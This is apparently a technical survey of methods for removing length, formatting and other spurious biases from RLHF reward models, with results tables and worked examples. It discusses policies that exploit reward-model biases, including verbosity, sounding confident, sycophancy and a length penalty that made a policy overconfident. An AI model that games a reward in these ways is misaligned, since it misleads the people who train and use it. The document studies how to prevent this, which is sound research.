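Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships, and it can miss a length bias when computed across different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, which score 0 and 1, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, which score −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between score and length across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt scores one point more. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount, so a network can satisfy the penalty by lowering all the scores for prompts with long answers, while keeping the bias.

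### A fitted curve for length

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the straight line with a learned curve. The method, FiMi-RM, begins with an ordinary reward model. A small network f then sees only a response's length and learns to produce numbers that correlate with the reward as strongly as possible. After that, the two networks take turns, switching every eight steps:

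$$\text{curve: } \min_f\; -\big|\rho(r, f(\ell))\big| \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: } \min_r\; \ell_{\mathrm{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, f(\ell))\big|$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation within a batch and ℓ_BT is the usual preference loss. The method reduces the correlation between the reward and the best available prediction of it from length. If the curve fitted perfectly and the correlation reached zero, responses of every length would have the same average reward.

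The fitted curve was not straight. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases declined slightly.

The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, used them to select or train policies, and compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean tokens |
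|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of 8 | Ordinary | 68.3% | 73.8% | 148 |
| | ODIN | 71.4% | 75.6% | 115 |
| | FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 76.4% | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | Ordinary | 58.6% | 61.7% | 254 |
| | ODIN | 58.9% | 63.2% | 244 |
| | FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 67.3% | 174 |
| Gemma2-9B, DPO | Ordinary | 57.4% | 59.8% | 267 |
| | ODIN | 58.0% | 61.2% | 214 |
| | FiMi-RM | 59.5% | 61.6% | 189 |

The ordinary win rates rose even though the responses became shorter and the judge tends to favour long ones, which is good evidence of a real improvement. But these tests are mild. For DPO, the reward models only relabelled 8,000 existing pairs, so the policy could not search for responses that the corrected reward would overrate.

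### Removing information about length

A correlation penalty acts on the scores. DIR, the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), instead acts on the internal representation from which the network computes each response's score. It penalises mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it also captures nonlinear relationships.

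Let Δh be the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, and let b record whether the chosen one is longer. A small classifier q learns to predict b from Δh. For a batch of B pairs, the loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\,\hat I, \qquad \hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

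The expression in brackets compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own length label with how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. If the representation reveals nothing about length, the two are equal on average and the penalty is zero. The classifier and the reward model take turns, so the penalty keeps up as the representation changes. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would increase the information. The sign here is the one its stated aim requires.)

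Li and colleagues trained on the Skywork preference data, where chosen responses are shorter on average than rejected ones. The ordinary reward model still had a correlation of 0.533 between score and length on RM-Bench. DIR reduced it only to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. They then ran PPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 20,000 prompts. The first column of results is the average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, and the other two are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval:

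| Reward model for PPO | Nine-test average | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Public Skywork model | 63.3% | 29.4% | 13.2% |
| Product of experts | 63.1% | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| DIR | 66.2% | 31.3% | 19.7% |

DIR does best in every column, but length control still removes more than a third of its policy's win rate, so that policy must have written longer answers than the baseline and gained from their length. Its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, which accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points that the first-column average gained over the starting model. PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so the policy may have learned to answer in the expected form. DIR's lead over the other reward models is spread more evenly across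 the tests.

Li and colleagues also added the DIR penalty to DPO and compared it with length-regularised DPO. On a set of difficult prompts, the plain DPO policy won 44.1% of comparisons with the starting model, the length-regularised policy won 46.6% and the DIR policy won 49.1%. The average length was only slightly lower with length regularisation (691 tokens) and DIR (685) than with plain DPO (701).

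The same penalty works for any attribute that a developer can label. On data built using Zhang and colleagues' method, with pairs that favoured bold text and lists, the ordinary reward model chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

### Separating causal and non-causal factors

FiMi-RM and DIR need to know which feature to remove. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to avoid this. Its model, CausalRM, compresses the representation h of a response into two sets of numbers: a causal part z_c with 128 values and a non-causal part z_n with 512. Only z_c reaches the layer that computes the reward. The loss is

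$$\ell_{\mathrm{BT}}(z_c) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{KL}(z_c) + \lambda_2 \mathrm{KL}(z_n) + \lambda_3 \big\|h - \hat h(z_c, z_n)\big\|^2 - \lambda_4\, \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(z_n)$$

The KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and the squared term penalizes errors in reconstructing h from the two parts together. The last term uses the loss ℓ_adv of an adversary, a small network trained to predict the preference label from z_n. Training improves the adversary's predictions while changing the representation to make them worse, so z_n should end up with no information about which response people prefer.

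In mathematics, PPO with CausalRM raised a policy's accuracy on two benchmarks related to the training data from 66.9% to 74.0%, while PPO with the ordinary reward model raised it to 67.8%. On five other benchmarks, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 89.6% with CausalRM and to 83.1% with the ordinary reward model. In dialogue, with Qwen3-Max as judge, the policy trained with CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, lost 12.1% and tied the rest.

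CausalRM's reward also varied less with length. The researchers grouped correct mathematical solutions by length and calculated the average reward for each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, which was trained explicitly to remove the effect of length. The baseline models penalised long solutions here, so applying the usual length penalty would have made the bias worse.

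It is less clear why the method works. The adversary removes from z_n anything that predicts the labels, including length when the data is biased. The reconstruction term requires the model to keep that information, so it has to go into z_c, the part that the reward uses. On this reading, the loss could just as well push length into the reward as keep it out.

A theorem in the paper shows that the causal part is identifiable if the data come from several environments in which the spurious features vary but the basis of the reward stays the same, and if the learned causal part does not change between environments. The loss has no term that compares environments, so the theorem does not guarantee that this training identifies the causal part.

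The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Removing the adversary raised the standard deviation across length groups from 0.03 to 0.13. In another test, which changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the reward in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary model. Part of the gain may therefore come from recognising correct answers more reliably, which leaves less of the reward to depend on length.

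### Features left out and curves that do not fit

A regression adjusts only for the features in it. When LMSYS left length out, its regression attributed part of length's effect to lists. Similarly, a reward model that cannot use length may rely more on lists, headings or anything else that accompanies long answers. The developer can add those features too, but the penalties may interfere with each other. Li and colleagues used data with an injected bias towards the opening "Yes, you are right" and tested reward models on pairs where the worse response began with that phrase. The ordinary model was 82.6% accurate. A penalty on the phrase alone raised this to 88.6%, but penalties on both the phrase and length raised it only to 84.4%.

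The term can also have the wrong shape. Suppose the true bonus for length rises by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and then stops, which is roughly the shape FiMi-RM found. A developer who measures the slope on short answers and extends it in a straight line subtracts 5 points from a 500-token answer that had gained only 1. The odds that the corrected scores favor this answer over an equally good 100-token answer are then about 1 to 55. DIR avoids assuming a slope, but its length label records only which response is longer, so a gap of 5 tokens counts as much as a gap of 500. Developers who correct the scores of a finished reward model also have to choose a curve.

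### When length and quality are hard to separate

Every version of the method is less precise when there is little overlap. In the example with two chatbots, suppose A's answer had been longer in 990 of the 1,000 comparisons, with the same win rates of 70% and 50% in the two groups. The estimate would still be 60%, but one of the two win rates behind it would come from only ten votes. The estimate's 95% confidence interval would run from 45% to 74%, instead of from 57% to 64%.

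When the data cannot separate the effects of length and quality, the penalties determine which one the shared effect is attributed to. AlpacaEval's regression penalises the length coefficient, so it attributes the shared effect to the model's strength. ODIN and FiMi-RM penalise any correlation between the reward and length, so they attribute it to length. Their penalties can therefore remove real quality signal from the reward even when the labels contain no bias.

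Suppose annotators care only about quality, and quality and length both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. As shown earlier, a regression that measures quality accurately then gives length no weight. But quality itself is correlated with length, so a penalty that insists on zero correlation rejects it as a reward. The closest reward that passes is

$$r = q - \rho\,\ell$$

which penalises length although the annotators did not. With ρ = 0.5, the ratio between the two weights is the same as after complete balancing in the earlier example. This reward has a correlation of √(1 − ρ²) with true quality, which is 0.87 for ρ = 0.5 but only 0.44 for ρ = 0.9.

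The accuracy figures for FiMi-RM are hard to interpret for this reason. With Gemma2-9B, the ordinary reward model was right on 80.9% of the pairs in which the longer response was preferred and 47.6% of those in which the shorter one was. FiMi-RM scored 69.1% and 66.4%, which the researchers regard as a better balance. But near-equal accuracies can also result from overcorrection. In the earlier two-feature example, where annotators judged quality alone, the figures were 77% and 47%, and they became nearly equal only after balancing made the model penalise length. However, FiMi-RM's overall accuracy with Gemma2-9B rose slightly, from 66.4% to 67.3%, which is evidence against a severe overcorrection.

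Li and colleagues observed the overcorrection directly when they increased λ. On RM-Bench, raising it from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on Hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it on Easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9% and on Normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, from 73.6% to 71.3%. Accuracy on RewardBench also fell sharply. They used λ = 1 in their main experiments because it gave the best RewardBench accuracy, so the choice depends on how well that benchmark's labels separate length from quality.

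## Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

Many developers use a reward model that someone else trained, and they may have neither its preference pairs nor the budget to train it again. They can still correct its scores, or edit its internal activations before it produces them. The simplest correction is a plain length penalty,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell(y)$$

where ℓ(y) is the response's length and α is a rate that the developer picks. A rate that suits one reward model can be useless or harmful for another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied a commonly used rate of 0.001 points per character to 33 public reward models. The scores of one of them, Eurus-RM-7b, range over hundreds of points, so the penalty left the correlation between score and length at 0.31. Another model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, had almost no correlation to begin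 with (−0.04), and the penalty pushed it to −0.30.

### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang and colleagues estimate the correction from the scores themselves. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, and they estimate the bias with a standard smoothing method called LOWESS (locally weighted regression):

1. Score a large batch of responses and record their lengths in characters.
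2. For each response, take the part of the batch closest to it in length, by default one third. Give each neighbour a weight of (1 − u³)³, where u is its distance divided by the distance of the farthest neighbour.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of reward against length, and read off its value at the response's own length.
4. Repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to responses whose rewards lie far from the curve.
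5. Subtract the fitted value from the response's reward.

The table shows a single pass over five invented responses. Each fit includes all five but gives the farthest one a weight of zero. The last column applies the plain penalty of 0.001 per character.

| Length (characters) | Reward | Fitted average | Calibrated reward | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.45 | 0.4 |
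| 200 | 2.5 | 1.66 | 0.84 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 2.31 | −0.31 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 2.6 | 2.60 | 0.00 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 2.5 |

For the 200-character response, the weights from the shortest response to the longest are 0.89, 1, 0.89, 0.35 and 0, and the fitted line's value at that length is 1.66. The original reward ranks the longest response first. After calibration, the 200-character response ranks first because its original reward is far above the usual reward for its length. The plain penalty still ranks the longest response first, and would put the 200-character response ahead of it only at a rate above about 0.0017.

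Real batches are much larger, but calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. In a test on RewardBench, using about 150 pairs gave as much improvement as using half of the benchmark. The method needs only scores and lengths, so it also works when a developer can't access the reward model's weights.

Across the 33 reward models, calibration raised the average RewardBench score by 2.93 points, compared with 2.18 for the plain penalty. Applying the penalty first and then calibrating raised it by 3.11 points, which is the paper's headline figure. Calibration also reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty reduced it only to 0.21.

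RewardBench overstates the benefit of any correction against length, however, because always choosing the shorter response gets 60% of its pairs right, and 90% in the subset of difficult chat prompts. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the subtracted amount by a constant γ, the best average gain came at γ = 1.4, which removes more than the whole estimated bias, so some of the improvement reflects the benchmark's imbalance toward shorter responses.

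The results for trained policies are better evidence. The researchers sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, scored them, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair for DPO. They tried two policies with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with the average response length in characters in brackets:

| Policy and reward model | Starting model | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibration |
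|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 23.9% (1,967) | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 47.0% (1,521) | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 47.0% (1,521) | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

The plain penalty produced about 70% as much improvement as calibration. Its rate happened to suit these reward models, and responses sampled from the same policy tend to be similar in length, which limits the harm from a poorly chosen rate. With Gemma, the calibrated policy wrote longer responses than the penalised one and still had a higher win rate, so its advantage did not come from shorter responses. DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and both corrections reduced that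 loss.

Calibrating for length does not target other biases, such as FsfairX's strong preference for bold text. A developer can calibrate for formatting in the same way, by counting headers, lists and bold strings instead of characters. This raised the average RewardBench score by 1.86 points. Calibrating for both raised it by 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone, perhaps because length and formatting are correlated and the method gives differences in each equal weight.

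### When longer responses really are better

The calibration assumes that average response quality is the same at every length. Under that assumption, any rise in the fitted curve is bias. The calibration also requires enough responses near each length and a bias that changes gradually with length.

If the first assumption is false, the curve includes real quality, and subtracting the curve removes it. In the previous section's example, where quality and length had a correlation of 0.5, calibration would turn the correct reward q into q − 0.5ℓ, the same overcorrection that a penalty on all correlation with length produces. This hardly affects a comparison between two responses of nearly equal length, because calibration subtracts almost the same amount from both scores. Both the error and the bias that calibration is meant to remove grow with the difference in length.

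Huang and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a general mix of prompts, but not for a set in which every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. They suggest adjusting γ in such cases. In the experiment with Llama and FsfairX, raising γ from 0 to 1 in five steps lowered the average length from 2,404 to 1,867 characters and raised the win rate at every step, so γ gives fairly smooth control. But someone still has to decide how much of the reward for length is deserved, which can't be determined from the scores.

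The calibration also uses one curve for all prompts, whether they ask for tutorials or summaries, so it can remove the overall correlation but leave a correlation among responses to the same prompt. Best-of-n selection compares responses to the same prompt, and the next section covers how the calibration performed there.

### Projecting out a direction

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's internal representation instead of its scores. Just before the final layer, the model represents each response as a list of numbers, h. The researchers fit a linear probe, which is a direction in the space of such lists along which biased and unbiased examples differ:

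1. Run the reward model on examples with the unwanted feature and matched examples without it, and record h for each.
2. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the probe p.
3. When scoring a new response, replace h with h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, the response's position along p no longer affects the score.

If the final layer is linear with weights w, the projection changes the score by −α(w·p)(p·h). For example, if α = 1, w·p = 2 and the verbose version of an answer lies 0.6 further along p than the concise one, the verbose version loses 1.2 points relative to the concise one. In a reward model that penalises verbosity, w·p is negative, so the verbose version gains points. The projection can therefore correct a bias of either sign, unlike a plain penalty, which always shifts scores in the same direction.

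The researchers used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer nearly three times as long. An unbiased reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was concise or long.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
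| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

Before the projection, the older model favoured long answers and the four newer ones penalised them. The projection nearly closed the gap in the older model and narrowed it in the others, although the change in the last row was not statistically significant.

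Results on other kinds of prompt are harder to interpret. On RewardBench 2, the same probe reduced the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44. The researchers think the correlation rose because the probe removed an unfair penalty. That may be right for mathematics, where they know which answers are correct. On open-ended prompts, where the correlation was already positive, the probe could equally have added a bias.

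The projection also reduced the penalty for hedging. Before it was applied, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Afterwards, the loss was below two points in every model. The models did not simply come to favour hedging. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer. After the projection, it preferred the direct version 65% of the time on questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 34% of the time on questions where it had not.

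Correcting at full strength can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers attached confidence ratings to answers and measured how well each reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with ranking the question correctly. Projecting out the ratings at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged.

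The projection only partly corrected position bias, a preference for answers in a certain place in a list of options. On the mathematics questions, it cut the standard deviation of the older model's accuracy across positions of the correct answer from 27.7 points to 4.3. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6.

Projecting out agreement with the user did not fix sycophancy. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model sided with users' wrong suggestions less often on one set of tasks (16% of the time instead of 37%), but it also accepted correct suggestions less often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong (17% instead of 57%). The AllenAI model sided with wrong suggestions more often than before in mathematics. Agreement with correct and incorrect users seems to share a direction, so a projection cannot remove only the unwanted kind. The researchers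 also class reward models' preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to projection, because no single direction captures it.

The probes needed only 500 labeled examples from most datasets and 1,172 from a collection of 18 tasks. The researchers built these examples from questions with known answers, so they needed no new human preferences. The length projection lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, with a loss of about two points in the worst cases.

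### Switching off the features that detect formatting

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 features per layer, to edit six reward models built on that model. A language model wrote 500 answers in Markdown and a copy of each with the markup removed. The researchers ranked the features by how strongly and consistently the Markdown version activated them, and selected the top ten from the first ten layers. Whenever a reward model scores a response, the method sets those ten features to zero, rebuilds the activations from the rest, and continues the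 model's computation from there.

The results below are for two of the six reward models on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs and the plainer style in Easy pairs:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024) | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| | Ten features zeroed | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| | Ten features zeroed, chosen using RM-Bench responses | 82.0% | 74.4% | 60.5% |
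| | Average difference in activations subtracted | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Tulu 3 | None | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| | Ten features zeroed | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| | Skywork's ten features zeroed | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

In the main experiment, the six models' accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, with Tulu 3 gaining the most. The average gain was 7.3 points, while accuracy fell by 5.1 points on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal ones. Skywork's gain rose from 9.2 to 13.2 points when the researchers chose the features from the benchmark's own responses, but that result is weaker evidence of how the correction would perform on new data. Patterning, which required retraining, achieved a similar gain of 14.2 points.

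A correction made for one reward model may not work on another, as the bottom row shows. Skywork's features also detect formatting in Tulu 3, but Tulu 3 relies on them differently, and zeroing them made it favour the plainer response. Choosing the features also requires enough examples. With 100 pairs instead of 500, Skywork's gain on Hard pairs was only 1.4 points.

Sun and colleagues also tried a correction without the autoencoder, subtracting the average difference in activations between Markdown and plain versions from every response's activations. Skywork's bias reversed, and the average accuracy of all six models fell to between 48% and 60%. The projection in *One Bias After Another* works without sparse features and lowers accuracy only slightly, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion that effective debiasing requires them. Subtraction probably does worse because it shifts every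 response by the same amount, even if the response contains no Markdown, and does so in early layers, which affects all later processing. The projection removes only each response's component along the bias direction, just before the model computes the score.

The method also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers in mathematics and code lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and zeroing the politeness features raised it to 66.0%. However, the method requires an autoencoder that fits the reward model, and the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly. Passing one early layer through it changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, even with no features zeroed.

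*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides evidence that suppressing features can do wider damage. It studies a related fault, in which paraphrases or added phrases reverse a reward model's preference without changing the substance of either response. The paper compares two corrections. One suppresses the 200 features that such changes activate most. The other trains a small linear layer that takes all the features as input and adds a correction to the score. Training penalizes this layer for altering the scores of ordinary responses.

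The table shows how the two corrections performed on a 4-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model, for harmlessness pairs that the changes had reversed. The model's original accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 83.0%.

| Type of change | Correction | Preferences restored | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Features suppressed | 44.0% | 59.6% |
| | Learned layer | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Added phrases | Features suppressed | 60.5% | 57.9% |
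| | Learned layer | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Suppression reduced this model's accuracy on unrelated tasks by about a quarter, whereas the learned layer had almost no effect on it. But the learned layer needs pairs whose correct order is known, so it is a small amount of retraining rather than a label-free correction. It also works better on phrases it has already seen. On a Llama-based model, it restored 81.3% of the preferences that familiar phrases had reversed and 68.7% of those that new phrases had reversed.

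### What each approach can reach

A correction after training applies directly to the responses that the developer wants to score, so it can subtract a correlation between score and a feature such as length, whatever caused it. Balancing or reweighting the training pairs may not remove the correlation on new responses. On one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, the correlation between score and length barely changed.

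Correcting scores after training can also repair side effects of earlier data work, such as the penalty on long correct answers that curating data against verbosity may have caused in the newer models. Developers can easily change the strength of a correction for each use, which they cannot do with a finished dataset.

But subtraction can't give a reward model an ability it lacks. After the projection removed the older model's preference for long answers, the model's accuracy in mathematics was about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, because it had mostly measured length. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on Normal pairs, where style doesn't help, fell slightly in all six models. Better data can raise accuracy on these pairs. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model scored 95.0%, compared with 74.9% for the Skywork model in the table above.

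New labels are also the more promising remedy when the unwanted feature and the useful one share a direction. To stop rewarding sycophancy without punishing justified agreement, a reward model needs training examples in which the user is right as well as ones in which the user is wrong. Developers who train a policy by DPO directly on human labels have no separate reward model whose scores they could correct, so they have to change the preference pairs or the loss.

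## What happens when a policy is optimised against the corrected reward

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, the audit distribution. A policy trained on the corrected reward writes its own responses, which form the policy-induced distribution. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can work as intended on the audit distribution and still make the policy worse. For example, a policy that no longer gains reward from length may gain it from sounding confident instead. They call this reward bias substitution.

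### One correction, two starting models

Suppose a reward model can't check facts, and it adds 0.2 to an answer's score if the answer is long and another 0.2 if it sounds certain. The audit set has equal numbers of long certain, long hedged, short certain and short hedged answers. A developer uses this set to estimate the length bonus, gets the correct value of 0.2, and subtracts it. The corrected scores no longer depend on length, but they still include the 0.2 bonus for sounding certain.

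The starting model, however, writes only two kinds of answer, in equal numbers: long, hedged answers that are right 60% of the time and short, certain answers that are right 50% of the time. Under the original reward, each kind receives one bonus, so training does not change the mixture and 55% of answers are right. Under the corrected reward, only the certain answers receive a bonus. With β = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e², so 88% of answers sound certain and only 51% of all answers are right.

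The developer measured the length bonus correctly and removed all of it. The correction did harm because, in this model's answers, the length bonus had been offsetting the certainty bonus.

The same correction helps slightly with a different starting model. Suppose the certain answers are long and the hedged answers are short, with the same accuracies as before. Before the correction, certain answers received both bonuses, so they made up 98% of the policy's output. After it, they make up 88%, and accuracy rises from 50.2% to 51.2%.

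### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the policy trained on the original one. They ask how true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
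| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In the example, the correction causes harmful substitution for one starting model and success with a side effect for the other. The side effect is welcome because fewer answers sound certain. The definition counts a change in either direction, so a developer can't tell from a label alone whether the policy has started to exploit a new feature.

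Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve on the original reward. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, so that removing any of its influence on the reward does harm. Developers can tell which applies by training policies with different fractions of the correction.

The outcome can also depend on the audit set that the developer used to estimate the correction. In one simulation, the reward had a curved relation to length. An audit set of mostly short responses gave a slope of −1.40, while one centred on the average length gave +1.00. With the same reward model and starting policy, subtracting the negative slope raised true quality by 0.14, and subtracting the positive slope lowered it by 0.10.

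### What an audit cannot settle

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes. Their proof uses a reward model whose score is the sum of length, one other spurious feature and true quality. In the audit set, the three are independent and each has a variance of 1, and the correction subtracts length.

If the starting model's responses are normally distributed, the change in each average after the correction depends on how that feature varies with length in the starting model's output:

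$$\Delta_{\text{other}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{other})}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}$$

Four starting models then give four different outcomes. The figures below use β = 1:

| Correlation of length with the other feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
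|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so any audit score is also the same in every row, even one that uses the true quality of each audit response. In the substitution row, the other feature becomes less common, although the word "substitution" suggests the opposite. A correlation of −0.5 would make the feature more common, and the proof would work equally well.

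The theorem rules out using an audit to certify a reward model, but audits can still be useful because their scores may correlate with the quality of the trained policies. That correlation can be poor, though. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

A correction can also change the size of the scores, which tests of ranking don't detect. In one of the paper's examples, subtracting the length term makes the typical score about 26% larger, because length had been offsetting the other terms. The policy then behaves as if the developer had lowered β by about a fifth. Unless the developer first scales the corrected scores back to their original size, they can't tell how much of the change in the policy comes from removing the length term and how much from the larger scores.

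Lamparth and colleagues prove in a companion theorem that the outcome can be identified from the average features and true quality of both policies' responses. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same quantities. These quantities are hard to obtain in practice, because someone has to measure true quality and list the spurious features. A policy can still exploit a feature that is not on the list, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only "no substitution within the measured panel".

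Developers can sometimes predict the outcome without training a policy. If the audit set consists of the starting model's own responses, they can weight each response by exp(r/β), where r is the corrected reward, and calculate the weighted averages. In the example with hedged and certain answers, each certain answer gets 7.4 times the weight of a hedged one, which correctly predicts that 88% of the optimised policy's answers will be certain. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces responses that the starting model almost never writes, because the sample contains few or none of them.

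### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far it scores above or below the group's average. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

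| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The AUROC is the chance that the policy's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, where the policy only has to pick an option, did not change.

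The penalty shortened responses by 17%, as intended, but it also reduced the policy's correct answers on TriviaQA by about a quarter. Confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning alone.

Penalising length could plausibly make the policy sound more confident. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

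It is less clear that confidence explains the loss of accuracy, because stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The policy probably did not forget many facts, since its MMLU score held steady. It may have learned to answer open questions too briefly, or in a form that the test marks as wrong. In that case the main fault would be overcorrection. Both explanations fit the paper's definition of harmful substitution, which requires only that quality falls and another spurious feature changes.

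In the training experiment, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave in to users. A separate analysis had given reason to expect one. It covered 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers judged at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A policy under pressure to be brief could therefore have drifted towards endorsement, but a correlation between two features does not always lead to substitution.

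The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, and the researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of estimating how much the reward model favoured length. In tests described in the previous section, the same reward model scored long correct answers in mathematics lower than concise ones, so on some prompts there may have been no bias towards length for the penalty to remove.

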